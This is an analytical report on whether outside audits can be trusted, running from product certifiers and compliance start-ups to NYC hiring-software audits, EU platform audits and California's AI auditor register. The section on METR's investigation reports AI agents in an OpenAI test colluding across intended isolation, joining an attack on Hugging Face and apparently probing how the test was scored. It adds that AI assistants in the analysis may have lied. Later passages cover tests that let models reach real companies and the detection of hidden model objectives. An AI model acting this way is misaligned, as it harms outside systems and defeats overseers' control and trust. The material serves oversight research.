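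DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The court said TÜV should have noticed that PIP bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier to fill the implants it made. Reuters' *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021) reports that a Paris appeals court also found TÜV negligent in 2021, in a case brought by 2,700 women. TÜV blames PIP, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that French appeals courts reached very different decisions in 2021. France's top court was still ruling on the resulting appeals in May 2023.

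Much of the dispute was about how far a certifier must look beyond the documents it receives. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies have no general duty to test devices, read business records or make surprise visits, though they must act on signs that something is wrong. But a year later France's top court said TÜV's obligations included checking the implants and the documents on raw materials, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). Similarly, an AI auditor could compare a developer's computing bills with the list of models it says it has trained, because an auditor who examines only the listed models would miss a secret one.

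#### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up that investors had valued at $300 million, uses AI to help companies obtain security reports. These include SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former client accused Delve of producing fake reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that conclusions were ready before the audit period ended, and that reports called security measures effective despite missing evidence. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a post on a vendor's blog, repeats a claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports followed the same template.

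Delve denies the accusations. It says that independent auditors issue the reports and are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. But one of them, Karun Kaushik, admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of press coverage. Delve said it would drop substandard audit firms from its network and offer clients free new audits.

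The Delve episode is better evidence of how little the readers of such reports can see than of fraud. The allegations are unproven, and Delve has admitted much less than it is accused of. The accusations became public after a spreadsheet with links to confidential draft reports leaked, and the reports' intended readers don't seem to have raised the alarm. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a note by lawyers, observes that organisations may accept SOC 2 reports without examining what the auditor covered or how.

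### Why a false audit can be worse than none

A bad audit does harm when people rely on it. A hospital that knows nobody has checked an AI model may run its own tests or keep the model away from patients' records. An insurer may charge more or limit its cover. Both may drop these precautions if they see a clean audit report.

Suppose 100 unsafe AI systems come on the market, and buyers' own checks would keep 40 of them out of use. If rubber-stamp audits approve all 100 and buyers stop checking, 100 go into use instead of 60. If buyers ignore the audits and keep checking, the audits only waste money. The harm therefore grows with buyers' trust in the audits, so a scheme that earned its reputation with careful audits would do the most damage if its standards later slipped.

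Public authorities can make the same mistake. An Attorney General with few technical staff would sensibly investigate the developers with bad reports first, so a rubber-stamp audit could divert attention from the company that most needs investigating. In California, a court may treat an audit as relevant when someone sues over harm from an AI system.

Honest companies can also suffer. When the SEC banned BF Borgers, hundreds of clients had to look for a new auditor, Debevoise notes, and some of them presumably had sound accounts. If the accusations against Delve are true, some of its clients may have wrongly believed they were following the federal health data law, according to The Tech.

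### What keeps some auditors careful

Many auditors do careful work even though their clients pay them. An auditor with a good reputation can charge more, and loses that extra income if the reputation is ruined. Delve's case suggests that customers can react quickly once they suspect a problem. Inc. reports that clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were moving to competitors after the accusations appeared.

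Reputation may also explain which companies used BF Borgers. About 84% of its clients traded outside the main stock exchanges, and fewer than 30 were on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange, according to Fortune (2024). Larger companies have investors who recognise auditors' names, so they had more to lose by choosing an obscure one. Frontier developers resemble larger companies, which is a reason to doubt that they would hire a firm as bad as BF Borgers.

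But a good reputation doesn't guarantee good audits. Fortune also reports that inspectors found deficiencies in 66% of the audits they reviewed in 2022 at BDO USA and 80% at Withum, both established mid-sized firms. These rates probably overstate the problem, since the PCAOB picks riskier audits to inspect, but they are still high.

Reputation and liability deter careless audits best when mistakes come to light quickly and people can trace them to the auditor. If an auditor approves how a developer stores its model weights and thieves copy them a month later, she will have to explain herself. If she wrongly concludes that a model is trustworthy, the error might stay hidden for years, or the model might never have the opportunity to do serious harm. Liability is also limited because a victim must show that a better audit would have prevented the harm, and a small audit firm couldn't pay for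 the damage from a catastrophe anyway.

The auditor must also have more to lose elsewhere than she gains from the client. A Big Four firm that approved a dangerous AI company would risk its other business, although Andersen's partners in Houston took that kind of risk. A start-up founded to serve the Illinois market has no other business to protect. With only about eight developers to audit, a specialist firm could easily get a quarter of its income from one of them, and the prospect of repeat business would then give it a reason to be lenient.

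A shortage helps careful auditors refuse bad terms and write blunt reports, because an auditor with more requests than it can handle can easily replace a client that leaves. METR is in a particularly strong position because it also doesn't depend on developers' fees. This protects the audits that METR agrees to do, but a developer can still go to another auditor.

Finally, a developer may want a careful audit so that customers, insurers or investors will believe the result. An empty audit from an unknown firm would do little to convince them. If enough developers hire auditors with a record of criticising their clients, readers can become suspicious of a developer that doesn't, even if they can't judge the audits themselves. This only works if the public knows who did each audit and how that auditor's earlier conclusions turned out. The Illinois reports will carry the lead auditor's signature,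 but when the first ones appear, there won't be any earlier conclusions to compare.

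## How reliable have outside checks of AI been so far?

No law has yet produced an audit of how a frontier developer handles catastrophic risk. The closest evidence comes from New York City, which requires audits of hiring software, and from the European Union, which requires audits of large online platforms. Frontier developers have also let outsiders examine their models, but mostly on terms the developers set.

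### Hiring software in New York

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias. The employer must also post the results publicly and tell applicants about the software.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can post a poor ratio and keep using the software, although a rejected applicant's lawyer might use the figure against the employer.

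These ratios don't show whether the software picks people who do the job well, or whether it treats older or disabled applicants fairly. The auditor also has a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the audit may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice. The city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect.

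Fewer than 5% of employers in the best-known study of the law had posted an audit. In that study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 95% may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software falls within its scope. An outsider can't tell whether one of these employers uses no such software, has decided the law doesn't apply to it, or is ignoring the law.

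The audits that do exist are hard to find. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 and described extensive difficulties in locating them. *New Research*, a summary by Consumer Reports, a partner in the student study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits.

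New York City's own checks missed most of the potential violations of Local Law 144 that a state review later found. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 cases are only potential violations, but differences of opinion are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

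DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt say that, among other failings, the department did not review bias audits adequately, and that it has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. They work for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits, so stricter enforcement would probably bring the firm business.

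### Large platforms in Europe

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires each online platform and search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company meets each obligation, such as the duty to handle users' complaints promptly, and recommends changes where the opinion isn't positive. The company then publishes the report.

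Three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). These firms have plenty of trained auditors, so a staff shortage alone can't explain weaknesses in their reports.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the opinions in the first two rounds.

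| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Most services got a negative overall opinion even though auditors passed them on most obligations, apparently because failing one obligation is usually enough for a negative opinion. The three percentages for individual obligations add up to 100%, so they seem to exclude obligations on which an auditor gave no opinion. KPMG also sells audits in the market it is summarising.

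Even so, auditors do give negative opinions to clients who pay them. In 2025, 43% of the reports contained a negative opinion on a rule that requires platforms to tell people who complain about content, without delay, what they decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can check this by reading the replies to a sample of complaints.

Auditors gave no negative opinions in 2025 on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The platforms may have improved, but researchers who read the 2024 reports doubted that the auditors had examined the algorithms closely enough to find a failure.

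#### What the auditors avoided

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) uses EY's reports on Facebook and YouTube as its main examples. In the YouTube report, EY disclaims any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

EY also avoided interpreting the law. For its audit criteria, it copied the text of each DSA rule and, where available, added the definition Facebook's management used. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of certain complaints as within 72 hours. Under its contract, EY would not give legal interpretations.

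An audit can miss a problem that a user could find with a phone. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram don't keep users' choice of this feed. EY's audit report did not mention it as a problem, and Holznagel suggests this is because EY never worked out what an effective choice would require.

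The auditors can reasonably argue that the DSA is full of vague terms, and that nobody could compare the results if each firm invented its own meaning for them. Holznagel replies that some disagreement is healthy, much as lower courts differ before a higher court settles a question. He also notes that the Act requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it.

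*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled the same rules in 2024. YouTube's auditor reached a positive conclusion, writing that it had validated the platform's sorting of adults from minors "with reasonable accuracy", but gave neither a method nor an accuracy figure. Meta's auditor accepted users' stated ages as good enough. TikTok's auditor admitted that it could not get enough evidence about changes to the recommender system, and TikTok received a worse assessment.

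If this pattern is common, an auditor who is open about the limits of her work makes her client look worse than a vaguer competitor would. But the study covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe the missing methods. Solarova and colleagues also want auditors to use a technique they favour, in which researchers create artificial users and watch how the algorithm treats them.

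Earlier research on TikTok shows why auditors need such a test. The app told users why it had shown them a video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, it gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown. An auditor who relied on those explanations would have misunderstood the algorithm.

#### Silence during investigations

Some of the largest gaps are in areas where regulators already suspect a violation. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating the company. EY argued that the Commission might hold evidence that would contradict the audit's findings. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends withholding conclusions in many such cases. Albert thinks the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.

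FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), did not follow this practice. It gave its opinion on how X managed "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to public debate, even though the Commission was already investigating this. X was the only one of the first 19 services to get negative opinions on systemic risk. FTI found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law.

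For the second round, X hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, X then had no negative opinions on individual obligations, although BDO's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations. Successful opinion shopping would produce the same result, and only one other service, AliExpress, changed auditors that year. But X may have had other reasons to change, and EU law doesn't require a platform to keep the same auditor.

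A critical auditor can also keep its client. In the 2026 round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub had again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that these would push users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument. The two negative reports have informed the public but have not changed Pornhub's policy, and any change will probably have to come from the Commission.

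### HireVue's audit and its press release

Companies also commission audits voluntarily. HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. Critics had attacked the company for analysing candidates' faces, and in 2020 it hired ORCAA, an audit firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis and that the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

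Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and disagreed with that description. He wrote that ORCAA had examined one narrow use of the software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. The audit did not cover facial analysis or the predictions of job performance that had drawn much of the criticism. In his view, it could not support a claim about HireVue's assessments in general.

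Even if ORCAA did its job well, the public could still have been misled, because HireVue chose the scope and wrote the announcement. HireVue did let people download the report, so Engler could check the claim against it. Readers in Illinois will be able to do the same, unless the redactions remove the relevant passage.

### How outsiders have checked frontier models

In an appendix to their paper, Brundage and colleagues survey outside assessments of frontier developers as of January 2026. Where published sources were lacking, they relied on their own experience, and several of them work for evaluators. The survey is therefore well informed about evaluators' frustrations but may understate developers' reasons for caution.

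Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, so they rarely or never saw training data, the model's internal workings or even basic documents about its training. The US and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research sometimes had more access. In the deepest cases that Brundage and colleagues knew of, the evaluator saw some of the model's written reasoning, used a version with fewer safeguards, read a limited set of internal documents and interviewed one staff member.

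Evaluators often had only days or weeks to test a model. During that time, the developer might update the model, which could invalidate earlier results, or quietly switch to a weaker version when its servers were busy. Companies also often refused to promise not to train future models on the evaluators' questions. A model trained on a test can later do well on it without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

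Developers and evaluators negotiated a new confidential contract for each job, which set what the evaluator could publish. Regulators and the public rarely saw the terms. So if a report didn't mention a danger, readers couldn't tell whether the evaluator had looked and found nothing, had not looked, or had agreed not to mention it.

The documents developers publish with new models often mention outside testing only in general terms and don't name the evaluators, so those evaluators can't build a public track record. OpenAI and Anthropic have named some of their assessors, but Google DeepMind often reports outside assessments without saying who did them.

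Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and found few attempts to check whether a company's protections were sufficient against a clearly defined threat. Some of this has changed since January, because Anthropic and OpenAI have given more access to a few named groups, but their survey still describes the conditions behind most of the outside results published so far.

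### METR at OpenAI

The most detailed recent example of outside work concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its own account (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI had been testing many AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and had meant to keep them apart. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

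Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The visit was originally planned to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, with more data each time. For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The third visit added nearly 1,200 from a broader search, though some overlapped with the first set. The new records led the team to revise its report substantially. For example, the team had thought a term in the messages referred to a project phase, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. A report written after two days would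 have been noticeably worse, and some evaluators get not much more time than that with a new model.

The team answered only seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. An auditor under the Illinois act would need to examine some of these. The team also couldn't use the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly.

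There were more than a thousand very long records, too many for three people to read in six days, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident. METR reports that its AI assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and says it can't rule out that they lied. Future auditors will probably face the same choice between reading a small sample themselves and trusting a model to read everything.

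OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the engagement. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Including such a statement takes little effort and gives readers an independent account of the redactions, whereas Illinois only requires developers to explain their own redactions.

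METR also admits that it felt some pressure because it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It says this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

This was an investigation of one incident, with no set criteria and no verdict on whether OpenAI had complied with anything. Its evidence about what happened looks fairly strong. The team checked a random sample of 100 messages against its records and concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant traffic. The team also describes the weaknesses of its work at length, which the DSA researchers could not say of most platform audits. But the work took at most 18 person-days on site, while the cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit of a whole company implies about 26 person-months.

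### When the test itself does damage

In 2026, misconfigured tests run with the security company Irregular let AI models reach the systems of real companies. Irregular is an established evaluator, which Brundage and colleagues list with METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio among the few specialist private evaluators.

The failures are poor evidence about whether Irregular can judge how dangerous a model is. An evaluator could be very good at writing realistic hacking tests but careless about sealing them off from the internet. When a developer and a vendor run a test together, each may also assume that the other has checked the setup. The Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself, so running tests in-house doesn't remove the danger.

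They are better evidence that a vendor's reputation doesn't guarantee safe testing. A buyer or regulator would have had little way to check in advance how carefully a vendor isolates its tests, because the contracts are confidential and reports often leave out the methods. While a careless accountant may miss a fraud, a careless tester with access to a model that is good at hacking can cause the kind of incident the test was supposed to help prevent.

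### What this suggests about mandated audits

The Illinois audits will probably take place, because only a few well-known companies meet the law's thresholds. If Anthropic or OpenAI published no audit, journalists would notice even if the Attorney General didn't. New York's law, by contrast, depends on thousands of employers deciding for themselves whether it applies to them.

Auditors will probably report some of their clients' failures, most often missed deadlines, missing records and skipped approvals. They are less likely to challenge a developer's judgement about its models. European auditors chose to rely on management's definitions, but Illinois law makes the developer's framework a large part of the standard. An accounting firm might also withhold its conclusion on any matter the Attorney General is investigating, unless the state makes clear that it expects one.

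We can't tell from the record how often a frontier audit will approve an unsafe company. To measure that, someone would have to examine the same company again with equal or better access. The comptroller did this for New York's enforcement and found far more problems than the first review had. Nobody seems to have done it for the DSA audits, so the fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% could mean that the platforms improved, that the auditors became more lenient, or both.

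The frontier cases are also limited as evidence because the developers volunteered. OpenAI shared more data than it first planned, and METR had the right to comment on the redactions. A developer that lets an auditor in only because the law requires it may be less generous, and may choose an auditor that asks for less. But a legal right to materials would help an auditor whom a developer could otherwise turn away.

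An audit of ChatGPT should soon offer a closer comparison. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. The yearly audit duty also applies to it. The audit will cover different risks from the Illinois audit, but it should show whether an auditor hired by a frontier developer will give an opinion on how a language model behaves or disclaim one, as EY did for YouTube's algorithms.

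## Does registering auditors and publishing their credentials keep out bad ones?

From 2029, auditors will have to be on California's new register to sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. The register won't keep out incompetent auditors, because the state will not test applicants before listing them. It should make bad auditors easier to trace, and officials can remove them after a complaint. California's voluntary designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs) could exclude weak applicants, if the state sets demanding criteria and finds people able to apply them.

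### What each kind of credential proves

The terms for these schemes are easy to confuse, and a firm that calls itself "state-registered" may give the impression that somebody has examined it. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper on whether AI assurance should become a profession, distinguishes certification from accreditation. Certification recognises the competence of individuals, usually after training and an exam. Accreditation is an assessment of an organisation's competence, generally by an official body.

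| Scheme | What the applicant must show | What happens if it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The required information | Where registration is compulsory, the auditor must stop work |
| Certification | Knowledge or skills, usually in an exam | The person loses a title but can usually keep working |
| Accreditation | That the organisation is competent and follows sound procedures | The organisation loses its official recognition |
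| Licensing | Competence, before starting work | The auditor must stop work |

California's register has the legal force of a licence without the entry test.

How much a register helps buyers depends on its entry test. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 firms want to audit AI companies and 60 of them are competent. If the register accepts everyone, a buyer who picks a firm at random has a 60% chance of getting a competent one. If it requires an exam that 90% of the competent firms and 60% of the others pass, it lists 54 competent firms and 24 incompetent ones, and the buyer's chance rises to 69%. If it instead requires a review of past work that 80% of the competent firms and 20% of the others pass, it lists 48 competent firms and eight incompetent ones, and the chance is 86%.

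A developer that wants an easy audit will look for a firm willing to provide one. There are only about eight large frontier developers, so eight bad firms would be enough to serve them all. A credential alone can prevent rubber-stamp audits only if it excludes nearly every firm willing to do them. A weaker credential can still help investors and journalists notice when a developer chooses an auditor that lacks it.

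Strict credentials can also fail to stop fraud. BF Borgers was a licensed accounting firm registered with the PCAOB when it copied old working papers and changed the dates. But because firms need official permission to audit listed companies, the SEC could stop BF Borgers from doing so once it discovered the fraud.

### How a weak firm would fare under AB 1405

A three-person firm whose founders have built customer-service chatbots but have never examined a frontier model for danger might decide to sell audits in California.

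#### Getting on the register

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the law, which requires an audit firm to file its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words. The firm must also pay an annual fee no higher than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. Its founders could do most of this in an afternoon. The law sets no minimum qualification, so a firm without certifications can leave that entry blank. It also states no ground on which the Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, can refuse a complete application.

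The most demanding item is a standard operating procedure. The firm must list any standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. If the founders claim that their test detects dangerous biological knowledge, they have to describe their grounds, and a specialist could learn a lot from that description. But the founders can copy a list of well-known standards from a competitor, make no claims about accuracy, and redact anything they can reasonably call a trade secret. The agency has no duty to check whether the procedure works.

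The agency then publishes the filing and a registration number, with a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement. So far, the state has only listed the firm. A knowledgeable reader might be suspicious of the empty certifications entry, but a hospital manager looking for reassurance might not.

The firm must display its registration number on all advertising for covered audits, which helps anyone who wants to look it up. But the advertising doesn't have to repeat the notice that the state isn't endorsing the firm, so some readers may take the number as a mark of quality.

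Firms have 90 days to report a change that materially affects their published information, so the register could still list a lapsed certification for most of the time a light audit takes. A firm whose only biologist resigns may have nothing to update, because the law doesn't require a list of staff.

A firm that ignores the register would be breaking the law, but AB 1405 sets no specific penalty for that. The Attorney General could probably rely on California's general law against unlawful business practices.

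#### Doing the audit

The team assigned to an audit must together have the knowledge and skills to perform it competently, including any specialised expertise it needs. Our founders would probably fail this requirement if they audited a frontier developer. But they decide for themselves whether they meet it, and officials are unlikely to check unless someone complains.

The law also requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. Such standards exist for checking who can access the model weights, but there are few for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities.

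The audit report must list anything within scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. This could reveal a firm's limits if the firm knows them. A firm with no way to test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons would have to say so. But a firm that doesn't know its limits might ask the model a few questions about viruses, see it refuse, and report no gap.

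The law requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited. It doesn't require anyone to publish that report or send it to the state, and the register won't show which companies a firm has audited. A developer that wanted a rubber-stamp audit would have no reason to complain about the auditor. The public will have to rely on other laws, such as the Illinois duty to publish a redacted report, to see any of an auditor's work.

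California's privacy agency has proposed more specific rules for audits of data brokers, which trade in personal information. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* reports that the auditor's findings could not rely primarily on managers' assurances or a policy's existence. Under penalty of perjury, an executive would have to certify the auditor's qualifications and access, and attest that nobody had tried to influence the audit. Similar rules for AI audits would make it riskier for a developer to knowingly hire our founders.

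#### Removal

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The firm is not allowed to stop employees from doing so when they have reasonable cause to believe it is breaking the rules, or to retaliate if they do. Employees may well be the best source of these reports. At BF Borgers, for example, they were in a position to see that planning meetings recorded in the files had never happened.

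The agency may investigate after receiving a report. If it finds a violation, it can remove the firm from the register, but must first explain its reasons and give the firm a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal. This protects honest firms from malicious complaints, but it also gives a careless firm at least one chance to improve after it has misled somebody.

The agency must keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered plus ten years, and share them with other state agencies when needed for enforcement. The law doesn't require the agency to publish them, even when it has confirmed a violation. It also doesn't bar the owners of a removed firm from registering a new company. A buyer who searches the register might therefore see an auditor's certifications but not its past misconduct.

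The agency could strengthen the scheme without new legislation, because AB 1405 allows it to adopt further professional standards on competence and independence that registered auditors must follow. For example, it could require the lead auditor of a frontier developer to have examined a frontier model before.

#### The exception for accountants

Accountants and accounting firms must register too, but the law treats them as meeting the rule on the team's competence if they follow their profession's standards. The profession's code also requires competence, so an accountant who takes on an audit she doesn't understand still breaks a rule.

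The difference for an accountant is who decides whether she broke the law. If the agency concludes that an accountant in good standing violated the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its usual procedures and reports back. The Board would need outside help to decide whether a firm misjudged a test of a model's hacking ability.

### What an IVO has to show

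The founders would have more trouble becoming an IVO. According to the text in GovBuddy, an applicant must submit its qualifications, its proposed methods, and any documents the agency needs to verify them. The agency can therefore check claims that it would publish on the register without checking. If the founders claimed to employ a biosecurity expert, an official could ask for proof.

Whether registration and published credentials keep out bad auditors depends on the criteria, which are due in May 2027. SB 813 requires "sufficient technical expertise" but doesn't define it. A short online course might be enough under lenient criteria, while strict ones might require an applicant to show that its team had found a serious fault in a frontier model.

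The minimum criteria refer to an AI system or model "in operation". It isn't clear whether this includes models that a company is still training or uses only internally. An applicant might qualify by showing only that it can assess products on sale, even though the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. The agency can set broader criteria and would be wise to do so.

An IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its governance or in funding that bears on its independence. It can redact these reports to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years. The reports should expose some problems that appear after designation, such as a new source of money, but they won't reveal much about the quality of the audits because an IVO doesn't have to submit a sample of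 its work.

California's Government Operations Agency needs people who can tell a good application from one that only looks good. An earlier version of SB 813 gave part of this work to a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final act leaves it to the agency, with advice from working groups. The agency could have the same trouble as the US Defense Department, which didn't properly check that all its cybersecurity assessment firms were eligible.

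IVO designation is voluntary, so even if it is well run, a developer can hire a registered auditor that never applied for it or was turned down.

In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by the governor recommended that California license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). One of the panel's four members, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, has argued for years that governments should license private bodies to oversee AI.

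If the legislature followed this advice, the founders could no longer sell these audits just by filling in a form. A licence would combine the IVO's competence check with the register's ban on unapproved auditors. Licensing would also make the agency's mistakes more serious, because a good auditor it wrongly rejected would be kept out of the market.

### The certificates an auditor could list

Several organisations already offer credentials that an AI auditor could list on the register. None of the four in the table tests whether someone can judge the dangers of a frontier model.

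| Credential | Who or what it covers | What it examines | Relevance to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that certify companies' AI management | Impartiality, procedures and auditors' competence | Useful for checking how a developer manages risk |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | People who already hold a recognised audit qualification | Knowledge of AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques | General |
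| ForHumanity's certificates | Individual auditors | Knowledge of particular sets of audit criteria | Mostly about other harms |
| AEF-1 | A single outside evaluation | Independence, access and transparency | Direct, but it doesn't test skill |

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. An accreditation body checks the certifier, which in turn checks the AI company. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO 42001 certificate, so at least one certifier has some experience of a frontier developer. But such a certificate mainly shows that the company has a system for identifying and handling risks. A company could have an orderly procedure for approving releases and still misjudge whether a model can help build a weapon.

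ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers an AI certificate that builds on an existing audit qualification, so holders should already know how to sample records and document a conclusion. The exam tests whether they understand how companies build, run and control AI. An accountant who passed it would be better prepared to talk to a developer's engineers, but she wouldn't have had to test what a model could do with its safeguards removed.

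ForHumanity is a charity that writes audit criteria and trains people to use them. NTIA describes a ForHumanity certificate that trains auditors to find ways an AI system could harm people with disabilities. This training is useful for auditing hiring software or public services, but it doesn't prepare anyone to assess a cyberattack by AI agents.

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation and calls for evaluators to disclose how far each project met them. The disclosure would show whether the developer paid for the work, restricted access or could edit the findings, so AEF-1 is the credential most likely to expose a badly limited frontier evaluation. But the disclosure wouldn't reveal whether an independent evaluator with unrestricted access had chosen a poor test.

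A practical exam could fill part of the gap. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something close to one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. A certifying body could test candidates on a similar model. It would have to control for access, because a skilled team can fail when it doesn't have enough access to the model.

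An exam with a planted fault would have limits too. Candidates would know there was a fault and keep looking until they found it, whereas a real auditor has to decide when to stop. The exam would also need new models regularly, or it would soon mainly test whether candidates had heard about the old ones' faults.

### Why the profession hasn't settled on a test

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write technical standards, or train and certify others. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience in risk management. They disagreed about how much of each someone needs and how to apply it in practice. They supported certification or accreditation in general, but disagreed about who should award it. Some feared that certificates wouldn't make auditors' practices consistent enough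 to improve the results.

Supporters of standards valued them because they tell an auditor what to cover, but some practitioners complained that they also narrow the work. An auditor with a list of 50 controls may check all 50 and ignore a danger that isn't on the list, particularly if her client pays only for those checks.

The study found these disagreements in fifteen interviews, which are too few to show how common each opinion is. It also covers AI assurance in general, so only some of the interviewees judge frontier models.

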